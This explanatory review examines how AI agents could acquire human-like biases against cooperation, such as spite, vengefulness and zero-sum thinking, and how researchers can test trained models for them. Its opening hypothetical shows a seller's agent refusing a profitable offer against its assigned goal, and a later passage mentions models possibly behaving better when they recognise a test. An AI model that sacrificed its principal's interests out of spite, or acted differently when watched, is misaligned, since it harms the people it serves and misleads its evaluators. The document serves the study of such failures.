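# How AI systems can acquire human-like biases against cooperation, and how to tell where a bias came from

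## Two ways an AI system could come to cooperate badly

A bias against cooperation is a systematic tendency to lose joint gains for reasons that an agent's assigned goal does not justify. People have several such biases. They mistake a gain for the other side for a loss of their own, take revenge even when it harms them, and favour their own group. AI systems now bargain and buy on behalf of people and companies, and a trained system could develop similar biases. It could have an inherited bias, which it learns from people through the text they write and the judgements they give during training. Or it could have a selected bias, which arises in competitive training with no human example to copy, because agents or policies with the bias score better and the training process keeps them.

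Suppose a company sends an AI agent to sell some surplus equipment and tells it only to bring in as much money as it can. A sale would create a gain of $100 for the two sides to divide. The buyer's agent makes a final offer that leaves $20 of the gain to the seller and $80 to the buyer. There is no other buyer, the two will never deal again, and nobody else will hear of the outcome. The seller's agent refuses, and both sides get nothing. It has given up $20 to deny $80 to a partner whose offer was unfair. Deterrence cannot explain the refusal, since no later buyer will learn of it. The agent may have copied people, who often do this, or competition in training may have shaped it, and the log would look the same in either case.

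The case is invented, but language models have done something close to it. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared people with 4,068 simulated participants run on four older models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1). In an anonymous, single-round game, one player divided 30 points between itself and a receiver. An onlooker with 10 points could then pay a price, which varied from 0 to 9 points, to cut the divider's earnings to zero. All four models punished more often than people did. Human punishment rose gradually as the split became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14. Higher prices also deterred the models less than they deterred people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more. The comparison is limited because the punisher was an onlooker who had lost nothing, and because the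 main study asked participants to report their feelings before each decision. That question by itself increased punishment, and in three of the four models it did so by more than in people.

### Social dilemmas and the ultimatum game

Researchers study such behaviour in small games with known payoffs. In the commonest kind, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and four letters stand for what a player can get: R if both cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (a group that works to prevent extreme suffering caused by advanced AI), gives the conditions for a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), beat cooperating alone (R > S), and beat an even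 chance of exploiting or being the one exploited (2R > T + S). And at least one of two quantities must be positive:

greed = T − R

fear = P − S

Greed is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Fear is what a player saves by not cooperating alone. Clifton's version of the best-known social dilemma, the Prisoner's Dilemma, has these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
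|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Here T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, so greed and fear both equal 1. Whatever the other player does, defecting leaves a player one point better off. If both defect, they get −2 each instead of the −1 each they would get by cooperating. For the Stag Hunt, Clifton uses T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Greed is now −1, so nobody gains by exploiting a cooperator, and fear, still 1, is the only reason to defect. This difference matters when looking for a bias, because an agent told to maximise its own points has a good reason to defect in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the Stag Hunt it loses a point if it defects on a partner who was going to cooperate.

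The opening case belongs to another family, the ultimatum game, which Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this should offer the smallest amount possible. In practice, people often refuse low offers. According to *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors of LLMs in Ultimatum Games* (2025), they also frequently refuse extremely generous offers, which can seem manipulative to them. Economists read the refusal of a low offer as costly punishment, in which the responder gives up money to enforce a norm of fairness.

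Language models can reproduce fine details of this human pattern. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models, like people, refused more low offers when the experimenters induced sadness or disgust in them. The paper also offers a mundane explanation: the ultimatum game is so widely studied that its results are probably well represented in the models' training data.

### The stages of training

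A language model is trained in stages, and a bias can enter in a different way at each one. In pretraining, the developer has a neural network predict an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) when it predicts wrongly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a story about a feud or a transcript of haggling roughly as people would have, because it has learned from so many similar texts.

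Developers call everything after that post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, people judge which of two replies is better, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. The developer can do this directly or with a reward model, a second model that predicts people's judgements and scores replies in their place. Reinforcement learning is the wider method of letting a model act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. The order of these stages varies, so finding out when a model acquired a bias requires that model's training history. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models, went through reinforcement learning before preference training, and then a further stage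 to align the models with a written charter.

Reinforcement learning can also pit a model against other agents, without a human judge. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play, in which the same model plays both sides, on zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 29 families of games. The game program computes each side's result R, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then raises or lowers the probability of that side's moves in proportion to R − b, where b is an estimate of that side's expected result in that game. A move that leads to a better result than expected becomes more likely, whatever it does to the opponent.

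One of the three templates behind these games is a negotiation over resources in which neither player sees how the other values the goods. Real negotiations like this often allow a deal that suits both sides, but *GameSmith*'s scoring rules that out, so every negotiation ends in a draw or with a winner and a loser. The developers' motive is clear, since a small model's average on 13 reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 64.9, though none of those benchmarks tests cooperation. Most of the gain came from learning to imitate recorded games that a larger model had played against itself, which brought the average to 62.5 before the small model played any games of its own. Any habit in the larger model's play, whatever its origin, could pass to the smaller one this way, including a bias that competition had produced.

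Even games that allow joint gains can produce uncooperative agents. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models in three social dilemmas, rewarding each agent only for its own score. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they removed the game's name and relabelled the two moves A and B so that a model could not simply recall the right answer. The models initially leaned towards cooperation, but training made them play greedily in all three games, and their average rewards settled at the level that greedy players get. Greed differs from spite, which means valuing harm to another for its own sake, so a greedy agent would still take the $20.

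Evolutionary selection works on a population of copies. In an evolution strategy, the developer makes N copies of a model, adds a small random change ε to the weights of each, scores all of them, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well:

θ_new = θ_old + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂ₙ εₙ

Here θ is the weights, α is the step size, and r̂ₙ is the normalised score of copy n. *Beyond the Best Guess* describes work by Qiu and colleagues in which the method matched ordinary reinforcement learning in many domains with 30 copies. It had long seemed impractical for large models because people assumed it needed thousands. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) compares the method to natural selection, and ordinary gradient training to the conditioning of an animal, because in this method variation comes before selection.

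Selection also happens more slowly outside any training run, as developers copy, modify, deploy, retain or abandon whole models. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these models and their descendants as the population, and compares the training of a single model to the growth of one organism. A bias can be selected at either level, meaning that its carriers scored better and survived.

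### How the question developed

Clifton's 2020 agenda already contained both routes. In a part on multi-agent training, Clifton asked whether such training would "result in human-like bargaining behaviors", such as accepting a loss to punish a partner who seems unfair. In a later part on systems with humans in the loop, Clifton noted that AI agents may take their objectives from humans, by seeking their approval, imitating them or inferring their preferences from their behaviour, and that humans tend to reject unfair splits in the ultimatum game.

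In a later overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton discussed evolutionary explanations of why some people value harming others. This preference may have helped people punish others, signal a willingness to bear losses in a dispute, get ahead of rivals, or benefit their own group at another's expense. Clifton suggested that some AI training might exert similar pressures, especially where agents adapt to one another and so keep setting each other new challenges.

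In 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* grouped the possible origins of spite in a trained system into four categories. Each can be considered as an explanation for why the agent refused $20.

Spite may act as a commitment device. If buyers can tell that an agent will accept a loss to hurt anyone who offers too little, they offer more, and the agent earns more during training. It then refuses the $20 even when refusing can't raise later offers.

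An AI system may learn spite because spiteful acts directly raise its reward, without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose that training keeps whichever agent ends up with more money than its opponent. The seller's agent finishes $60 behind if it accepts $20 while the buyer gets $80, but level if it refuses. Refusing is therefore the better move under relative scoring, which rewards agents for doing better than others rather than for how well they do themselves.

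The system may also infer spite from human preferences or behaviour. If developers train an agent to imitate someone who often retaliates without gaining anything from it, an objective that values retaliation for its own sake fits the demonstrations well.

An AI system could also come to cooperate badly through a failure of generalisation, in which a tendency that made sense in training carries over to situations where it does not. Human revenge may be an example. People probably evolved to be vengeful because revenge is a deterrent, yet in economic experiments they take revenge on partners they know they will not meet again. The Center also gives a toy example from machine learning. Two agents may cooperate throughout training because each would punish a single defection forever. Since neither defects, the punishment never happens, and training does not correct its harshness.

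The commitment device and the direct proxy are forms of selection, and inference from people is inheritance. A failure of generalisation can enlarge a bias from either source. Human revenge complicates this distinction. If evolution made people vengeful, then human text reflects the results of an older competition, and a model that copies it may act much like one that went through a competition itself.

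Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) described both routes in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They listed traits that evolution plausibly selected for in humans, including vengefulness, aggression and spite towards out-groups, under dispositions from competition. They warned that training could select for the same traits if developers score agents against one another or give them opposed objectives. They listed the mistaken belief that an interaction is zero-sum, self-serving judgements of what is fair, and also vengefulness under dispositions from human data. They asked whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict and whether such effects outlast later fine-tuning, and described questions of this kind as largely unanswered. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions experiments, unpublished at the time, on whether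 reinforcement learning on games with a fixed total payoff generalises to spitefulness.

### Human data enters twice

Hammond and colleagues mention human text and human feedback together, as two examples of human data, but anyone tracing a bias has to distinguish them. Pretraining text records what people do and say, including much that they disapprove of, and the base model has learned from it before any rater sees a reply. Feedback is a judgement on the model's own replies, and people may judge differently from how they act. A rater who would personally take the $20 might still prefer the reply in which the agent stands up to a mean buyer. Such raters could make a harmless base model vengeful, while raters who dislike revenge could suppress a tendency that came from the text. The example replies used in supervised fine-tuning fall somewhere in between, because they are text, but the developer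 chose them for the purpose and another model may have written them.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the distinction can matter. It compared three checkpoints, or saved versions, from each of seven families of open models: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after preference training or other reinforcement learning. Copies of each checkpoint played social dilemmas against one another for 200 rounds. When players could see the last forty rounds instead of the last two, average cooperation across six games fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, by 8 after supervised fine-tuning, and by 11 at the final checkpoint. In five of the seven families, the base model's cooperation rose. Most of the decline therefore appeared before preference training began, so an investigator who attributed it to the raters would have been examining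 the wrong data.

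## Deciding what counts as a bias against cooperation

*Coopshift* measured a fall in cooperation, but a model that cooperates less than before is not necessarily biased. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) define a bias as a pattern of judgement that systematically departs from a normative rule. Anyone who calls a model biased must therefore name both the tendency and the rule it departs from. For an AI agent, the rule follows from the goal its developer or user assigned.

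Defection in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore not a bias in an agent told to maximise its own payoff, but it is a mistake in one whose goal is the two players' total payoff. With the payoffs given earlier, each defection lowers the total by one point, whatever the other player does. In a repeated game, whether defection is a mistake also depends on the partner. It gives up later gains if the partner would have returned cooperation, but loses nothing if the partner never cooperates.

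Sometimes agents should not cooperate. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion as a distinct kind of failure that arises in competitive settings such as markets. Two pricing agents that refuse to fix prices give up a joint gain that their customers would have paid for. If the agents' goal includes obeying competition law, that goal justifies the refusal.

A trait can be reasonable in a person and still be a bias in the agent that copied it. People have no assigned goal, which makes their behaviour harder to judge. Someone who would rather lose $20 than accept an insulting offer isn't making a mistake by their own standards. But the seller's agent in the opening case had instructions to bring in as much money as it could, so the same refusal goes against its goal.

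An agent can lose joint gains because of a false belief about the situation, a preference that isn't part of its goal, or a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in this case. An investigator needs to know which of these is the cause, because accurate information should fix a false belief but will not change a preference. If a spiteful agent learns how much a deal would help the other side, it has another reason to refuse. An agent relying on a faulty rule of thumb may state the payoffs correctly when asked, yet still act as though they were different.

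Human negotiators show all of these faults. *A literature review of cognitive biases in negotiation processes* (Caputo, 2013) found that researchers had studied in negotiations only five of the 21 main biases known from individual decisions, among them overconfidence and self-serving bias. Negotiation researchers had identified five more, including the fixed-pie error and intergroup bias. Biased behaviour also varied with culture and mood, so any "human level" of a bias describes particular people in a particular setting.

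### The fixed-pie error

Suppose a seller and a buyer have to agree on a delivery date and payment terms. The seller gets 8 points for getting its way on delivery and 2 for getting its way on payment. The buyer's values are reversed. They can meet halfway on either issue, in which case each side gets half its points for that issue.

| Agreement | Seller | Buyer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 10 |
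| Seller decides delivery, buyer decides payment | 8 | 8 | 16 |

A seller who makes the fixed-pie error assumes that the buyer's priorities match its own, with 8 points on delivery and 2 on payment. If that were true, every agreement would add up to 10 points, and no deal could be better for both sides than meeting halfway. The seller also finds the better deal hard to propose, because it thinks it would be asking for 8 points and leaving the buyer 2. Both sides therefore lose 3 points, even though the seller wishes the buyer no harm.

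*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies in which most negotiators began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who discovered the other side's real interests early earned more than those who discovered them late. A substantial number also missed issues on which both sides wanted the same thing, which the paper calls the incompatibility error. For instance, a buyer and seller who both preferred the same warehouse might still "compromise" on one that neither wanted. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so a test for one will not necessarily find the other.

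*Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports that beliefs held before a negotiation did not predict its outcome, but beliefs that emerged in the first five minutes did. A negotiator who knows nothing about the other side has to assume something. The harm comes from failing to correct that assumption once evidence comes in. One reason people fail to correct it, according to *The Bamberg Trucking Game*, is that those who believe in a fixed pie settle for a compromise instead of looking for a solution that suits both sides.

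The setting can also weaken the error. *Multiparty Negotiations and the Fixed Pie Perception* (Montgomery, 2020) describes a study in which groups of several negotiators were as good as pairs at finding effective agreements. Laurie Weingart of Carnegie Mellon University explained that having more parties breaks the fixed-pie assumption and leads people to use more cooperative strategies. An agent that bargains badly with one partner may therefore do better in a group.

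### Zero-sum thinking

The fixed-pie error is a mistake about one negotiation, while zero-sum thinking is a wider habit of treating one person's gain as another's loss. *Zero sum mindset and its discontents* (2021) points out that strategies suited to a real zero-sum contest, such as aggression, do harm where both sides could gain. Even a tennis match, which only one player can win, gives both players exercise.

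The classic experiment, reported in *Zero-sum bias* (Meegan, 2010), took place at the University of Guelph in Canada, which forbids instructors from grading students against one another. If everyone does excellent work, everyone should get an A. Meegan told 556 students about a course in which 19 of 20 people had given a presentation, showed them the 19 grades, and asked what grade the last person would probably get. Half saw mostly high grades, and half saw grades spread evenly around the middle.

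High grades for the first 19 students suggest a generous marker or an easy task, so they should have raised the prediction for the last student, but they lowered it. Meegan's statistics imply that 66 of the 278 students who saw mostly high grades predicted a D or an F, compared with 12 of the 278 who saw the even spread. Predictions of an A or a B fell from 201 to 139. Half of those who saw the high grades still predicted an A or a B, so the bias shifted the answers of a minority.

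A second experiment, with 308 students, tested whether participants also made the reverse inference. If high grades are limited, a run of low grades should leave plenty of high ones for the last student. Although participants treated high grades as something that could run out, seeing low grades did not make them predict high ones; if anything, they predicted more low grades. A negotiator who reasoned this way would be alert to the other side's gains but would not see the other side's losses as good news.

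Meegan then reminded half of another 368 students that the university did not ration grades, and those students predicted low grades less often. The reminder should weaken a rule of thumb or a false belief, but not a wish to see the last student fail. Meegan favours the rule-of-thumb explanation and suggests that the rule may have evolved among people who competed for scarce goods, but warns that these experiments can't establish an evolutionary origin. The students could also have learned it from a culture in which people treat classmates as rivals for jobs. Their predictions may also have been partly reasonable, since Meegan concedes that courses in which nearly everybody gets a very high grade are rare.

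Researchers still disagree about what zero-sum beliefs are. Davidai (2023) lists accounts that treat them as a general outlook on social relations, a useful shortcut for thinking about how resources are divided, or an error about economic exchange. In an AI system, an error about economic exchange should appear only in questions about trade, while a general outlook should also appear in questions about immigration, office politics or grades.

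People can also be too quick to avoid conflict. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* reports a tendency to stay out of contests that would have benefited them. In one of its studies, 202 US residents read about two negotiations in a company, one over how to divide limited resources between departments and one over how to integrate their work. Someone who avoids the first kind on principle loses money by being too peaceable. An investigator who looks only for excessive conflict would miss excessive avoidance, and might make it worse while trying to reduce conflict.

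### Self-serving judgements of fairness

Two negotiators can both want a fair settlement and still fail to reach one, because each judges fairness in their own favour. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student played the plaintiff and another the defendant, and both read the same 27 pages of evidence. A judge had read the same material and awarded $30,560, but the students did not know this.

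Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy, and wrote down what they considered a fair settlement. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without an agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award took effect. In the early experiments that Babcock and colleagues review, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice those of defendants, and pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

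That correlation doesn't show what caused what, so a 1995 experiment varied when the students learned their roles. Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe the design. Some students learned their role before reading the evidence. Others learned it just before the negotiation, after they had read the evidence and made their guesses. The idea was that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. As expected, students who knew their role from the start settled less often.

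*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports a replication of the experiment in a computer laboratory. The effect was in the same direction but substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. The original experiment probably overstates the size of the bias.

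Assigning roles at random is essential to this work. Real lawyers also predict results that favour their own side, but Spamann (2024) notes an objection to treating that as evidence of bias, because lawyers choose which side to work for and may choose the side they already believe in. This problem is easy to avoid with an AI agent, since an investigator can give the same model the same file under each role.

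The students' guesses could be checked against the judge's award, but fairness has no such correct answer, so researchers check whether a person's view of it changes with their position. In an experiment by Messick and Sentis that Babcock and colleagues describe, participants learned that someone who had worked 7 hours had received $25, and said what a person who had worked 10 hours should get. On average, they said $35.24 if they had worked the 10 hours themselves and $30.29 if the other person had. Both averages fall between the results of two defensible rules, equal pay per person ($25) and equal pay per hour (about $35.71). The bias is the $4.95 difference between the averages. *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* describes a bargaining experiment with a similar ambiguity, in which the tokens were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. Splitting the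 tokens equally is then very different from splitting the money equally, and each player can sincerely prefer the split that pays them more.

Such ambiguity can prolong disputes. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes simulated labour disputes in which failure to settle caused a strike that cost both sides money. The further apart the two sides' self-serving views of a fair outcome were, the longer the strikes lasted. Background information about the dispute widened the gap. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of information, which would explain why more information does not help, since it gives each side more to select from.

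Some kinds of information therefore don't correct this sort of false belief. Telling people about the bias changed neither their guesses nor their settlement rate, because they expected their opponent to have it and thought themselves immune. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. In the 1997 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, with 98 business students, 9 of the 26 pairs who hadn't made the list failed to settle, compared with 1 of the 23 pairs who had. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. The sample was small, and participants may have guessed from the instructions what the experimenters hoped to see.

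### Refusals, revenge and group loyalty

Beliefs cannot explain why a responder refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game, because the responder knows what both sides would get. People refuse offers of less than 20% of the money so often that proposers would earn more by offering more. Some proposers still make such low offers in late rounds, after plenty of chances to learn this.

Several preferences lead to the same refusal. Suppose that an agent values its own dollars but subtracts a fraction *s* of every dollar the other side gets:

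value = own money − s × other's money

Accepting $20 while the buyer gets $80 is then worth 20 − 80s, and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses whenever s is above 0.25. If s is positive towards everybody, this is general spite. A vengeful agent has a positive s only towards those who seem to have done wrong. A different agent may merely dislike getting less than others, and care nothing about the money of people poorer than itself. All of them may refuse the $20, but they part ways in other situations, as this illustration with a moderately strong version of each preference shows:

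| Preference | Buyer chooses an 80:20 split | A lottery produces the same split | Chance to pay $1 to destroy $10 of a poorer, blameless partner's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| General spite | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Vengefulness | Refuses | Accepts | Does not pay |
| Dislike of getting less | Refuses | Refuses | Does not pay |

In an agent told only to earn money, each of these refusals is a bias, but they are not equally dangerous. An agent that dislikes getting less than others becomes harmless once it is ahead, while a spiteful agent remains dangerous. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, few people have a general desire to inflict great harm on others unconditionally, but the desire to punish perceived wrongdoers is ubiquitous. Human data should therefore contain far more vengefulness than general spite.

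Group loyalty needs a similar distinction. In a 2014 meta-analysis of experiments on cooperation within and between groups, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found that people cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). The difference was larger in social dilemmas (d = 0.42) than in games in which one person decides how much to give away (d = 0.19). The overall difference came from extra cooperation with the in-group, with little sign of hostility to outsiders.

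To tell whether a model favours its own group or treats outsiders worse than it otherwise would, an investigator needs to see how it treats a partner with no group label. If the model treats outsiders like unlabelled strangers and is more generous to its own group, it is showing favouritism, and it may be missing no gains from cooperating with outsiders. If it treats outsiders worse than unlabelled strangers, it may have a false belief about them, such as expecting them to cheat, or it may want them to do badly. The Center on Long-Term Risk reserves the term "group-specific spite" for an intrinsic wish to harm agents associated with a particular group.

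### When punishment is a bias

Punishment is the hardest behaviour to classify, because it harms both the punisher and the punished when it happens but can still leave everyone better off. Experimenters usually study it in a public goods game. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and chooses how many to put into a shared project. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor gets back less than they put in, even though the group receives 1.6 tokens. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A free rider, who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, ends with 44.

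The players then see what the others contributed, and may pay 1 token to take 3 tokens from somebody. The free rider gained 12 tokens by not contributing, so a fine of 12 removes the temptation. The fine costs the punishers 4 tokens, so the group loses 16 in all. If the free rider contributes fully from then on, the group gains 12 tokens a round and has recovered its loss after two rounds. The group can't recover the loss from a fine in the last round, because no rounds follow it.

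Experiments fit this arithmetic fairly well. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* summarises findings that punishment raises cooperation in public goods games, though the losses it causes sometimes exceed the gains. The net result improves when players coordinate their punishments or interact for longer. The paper adds that people also punish to enforce norms that do no good, such as norms of sexual purity in some cultures, so upholding a norm does not by itself justify punishment.

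Some people even punish those who contribute most. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. In some places people punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* lists students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among those who quickly took the chance for mutual benefit, and students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those who often paid to penalise people more generous than themselves. In some groups, such punishment cancelled the benefit of allowing punishment at all. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of high contributors in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

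These comparisons do not show what causes what. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that low cooperation may be a result of antisocial punishment rather than its cause. In its Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, increasing the number of players who cooperated led to more punishment of cooperators, the reverse of the pattern across countries. Motives are also uncertain. *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* notes that such punishment has led some researchers to consider human tendencies towards spite and extreme competitiveness, but someone who was fined earlier might also be retaliating against the person who probably fined them.

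Whether a punishment counts as "antisocial" also depends on the game. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* discusses a game in which contributions above the group's minimum add nothing to the collective benefit, so a high contributor may be wasting tokens. It judges a punishment by its effect on the group's cooperation and welfare, whoever the target is. Counting how often a model punishes cooperators is therefore misleading without first working out what the contributions achieve.

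For an agent with an assigned goal, the useful test is whether its punishment is calibrated to deter. Deterrence needs somebody who can learn of the punishment and change their behaviour. It also sets a reasonable size for the penalty. If wrongdoing brings a gain *g* and the wrongdoer expects to suffer the penalty with probability *p*, the smallest penalty that removes the temptation is

penalty = g / p

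To deter free riding, a free rider who gains 12 tokens should lose 12 if punishment is certain, and 24 if it happens half the time. A larger penalty destroys value without being needed for deterrence. So an agent that punishes to deter should punish less as the number of future meetings falls, stop when nobody can find out about the punishment, raise the penalty when offences are unlikely to be detected, and relent once the other side has changed. A vengeful agent punishes because of the past offence, so none of these changes need affect what it does.

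Jackson, Choi and Gelfand concluded in a 2019 review of research on revenge, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, that deterrence "may be among the least influential" of revenge's immediate causes. People do cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge, but when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent future harm. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than others, which would be surprising if they took revenge for protection. Because people's explanations are poor evidence of their motives, an investigator should put more weight on how a model's punishments change with the circumstances than on the reasons it gives.

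The calibration test has one difficult exception. When a known readiness to refuse low offers serves as a commitment device, the policy can benefit the system that holds it, even though each refusal looks like spite when judged alone. The Center accepts that one might in principle want an AI system to follow the punishment policy that would have been best to adopt in advance, but thinks this may be difficult in practice. This reasoning justifies a refusal only if others can learn of the policy before they act.

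Punishment by onlookers raises a further doubt about the human standard itself. In the laboratory, people pay to punish someone who has wronged a stranger, and *Outraged AI* used a game of this kind to compare models with people. The Center notes that researchers dispute how far such findings hold outside the laboratory, and cites a critical review of the anthropological literature by Nicolas Baumard from 2010. Baumard found that hunter-gatherers rarely punish cheats, and instead avoid them and find other partners. In most laboratory games, players can punish but cannot leave. A model that punishes exactly as often as laboratory participants may therefore still punish more than people would in ordinary life, where walking away is usually easier.

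## Measuring the bias in a trained model

A seller's agent may refuse a profitable offer because it has a bias or because it misread the prompt, and an investigator can't tell which from a single refusal. The investigator therefore has to test the model on many versions of the same situation. A biased model should keep cooperating too little when only the wording changes, and it should fail to cooperate more when the incentives shift in favour of cooperation.

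### Checking that the model understands the payoffs

The simplest check is the harmony game, which has no dilemma. Cooperating earns a player more whatever the other player does, and mutual cooperation gives the best joint result. An agent should therefore cooperate every time, whether its goal is its own points or the total. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time in this game. GPT-4o justified one defection by citing its partner's competitive reputation, which would make sense in a Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the harmony game. The newer Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time.

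A model that fails this check may be confused, but a spiteful agent could also defect to hurt its partner. The investigator should ask the model what each player would get from each pair of moves, in a separate conversation so that the question does not affect its play. If the model answers correctly and still defects, it has a preference or a rule of thumb that works against its goal.

A misread prompt can even look like cooperation. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. The payoffs were penalties, so lower numbers were better:

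| | Other picks A | Other picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Picks A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Picks B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

B is the cooperative move. One line of the prompt told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. Qwen3 cooperated more often when told it was selfish than when told it was cooperative, by 91 percentage points at the smallest payoff size and by 68 at most of the others. Grok 4.20 showed a weaker version of the same reversal.

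Han and colleagues don't settle the cause, but a model that mistook penalties for gains would produce this pattern. B would seem to earn it 10 points instead of 6 if the other player chose A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player chose B. A selfish model would therefore pick B, which the researchers record as cooperation. A cooperative model making the same mistake would pick A, because the pair would seem to earn the most points, 12, if both chose A. The Chinese and Arabic prompts made this mistake easier to make because they listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward.

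### Changes that should make no difference

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives as they were, provided that the payoffs are all the agent cares about. Han and colleagues multiplied their penalties by ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. Cooperation changed in all five models:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
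| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

An investigator who tested Grok 4.20 at only one scale could have reported almost any disposition, depending on the scale chosen. Averaging over models would not have helped, because some cooperated more as the numbers grew and others cooperated less. Within every model, the effect of scale was also about twice as large in some prompt languages as in others, and the language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model.

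The wording of a game also affects how models play it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that began with the named Prisoner's Dilemma and removed its cues one by one. The larger models still cooperated in nearly every game after the researchers removed a hint about the equilibrium, made the story neutral and rescaled the payoffs. But when the researchers renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an erratic mixture of moves, which means that much of their apparent cooperativeness had depended on the moves' names.

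Tests therefore need neutral labels at a minimum. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) drew the names of the moves at random from six pairs of letters, such as J and F, and shuffled the order of the moves. A model may still recognise a famous game from its payoffs, so the Circle-and-Square researchers also generated 48 random games that could not have appeared in a textbook.

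A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,535 high-stakes stories and used another model to check their reasoning for signs of this recognition. The check found signs in 0.34% of samples, though it misses any awareness that a model does not write down.

### Changes that should make a difference

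Whether the players will meet again should matter a great deal. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that the partner cooperates until somebody defects and never again afterwards. Cooperating throughout earns R / (1 − δ) on average. Defecting earns T at once and P in every later round, or T + δP / (1 − δ) in all. Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

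*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which puts the threshold at one half. With a 99% chance of another round, cooperating earns 200 points on average and defecting earns 102.

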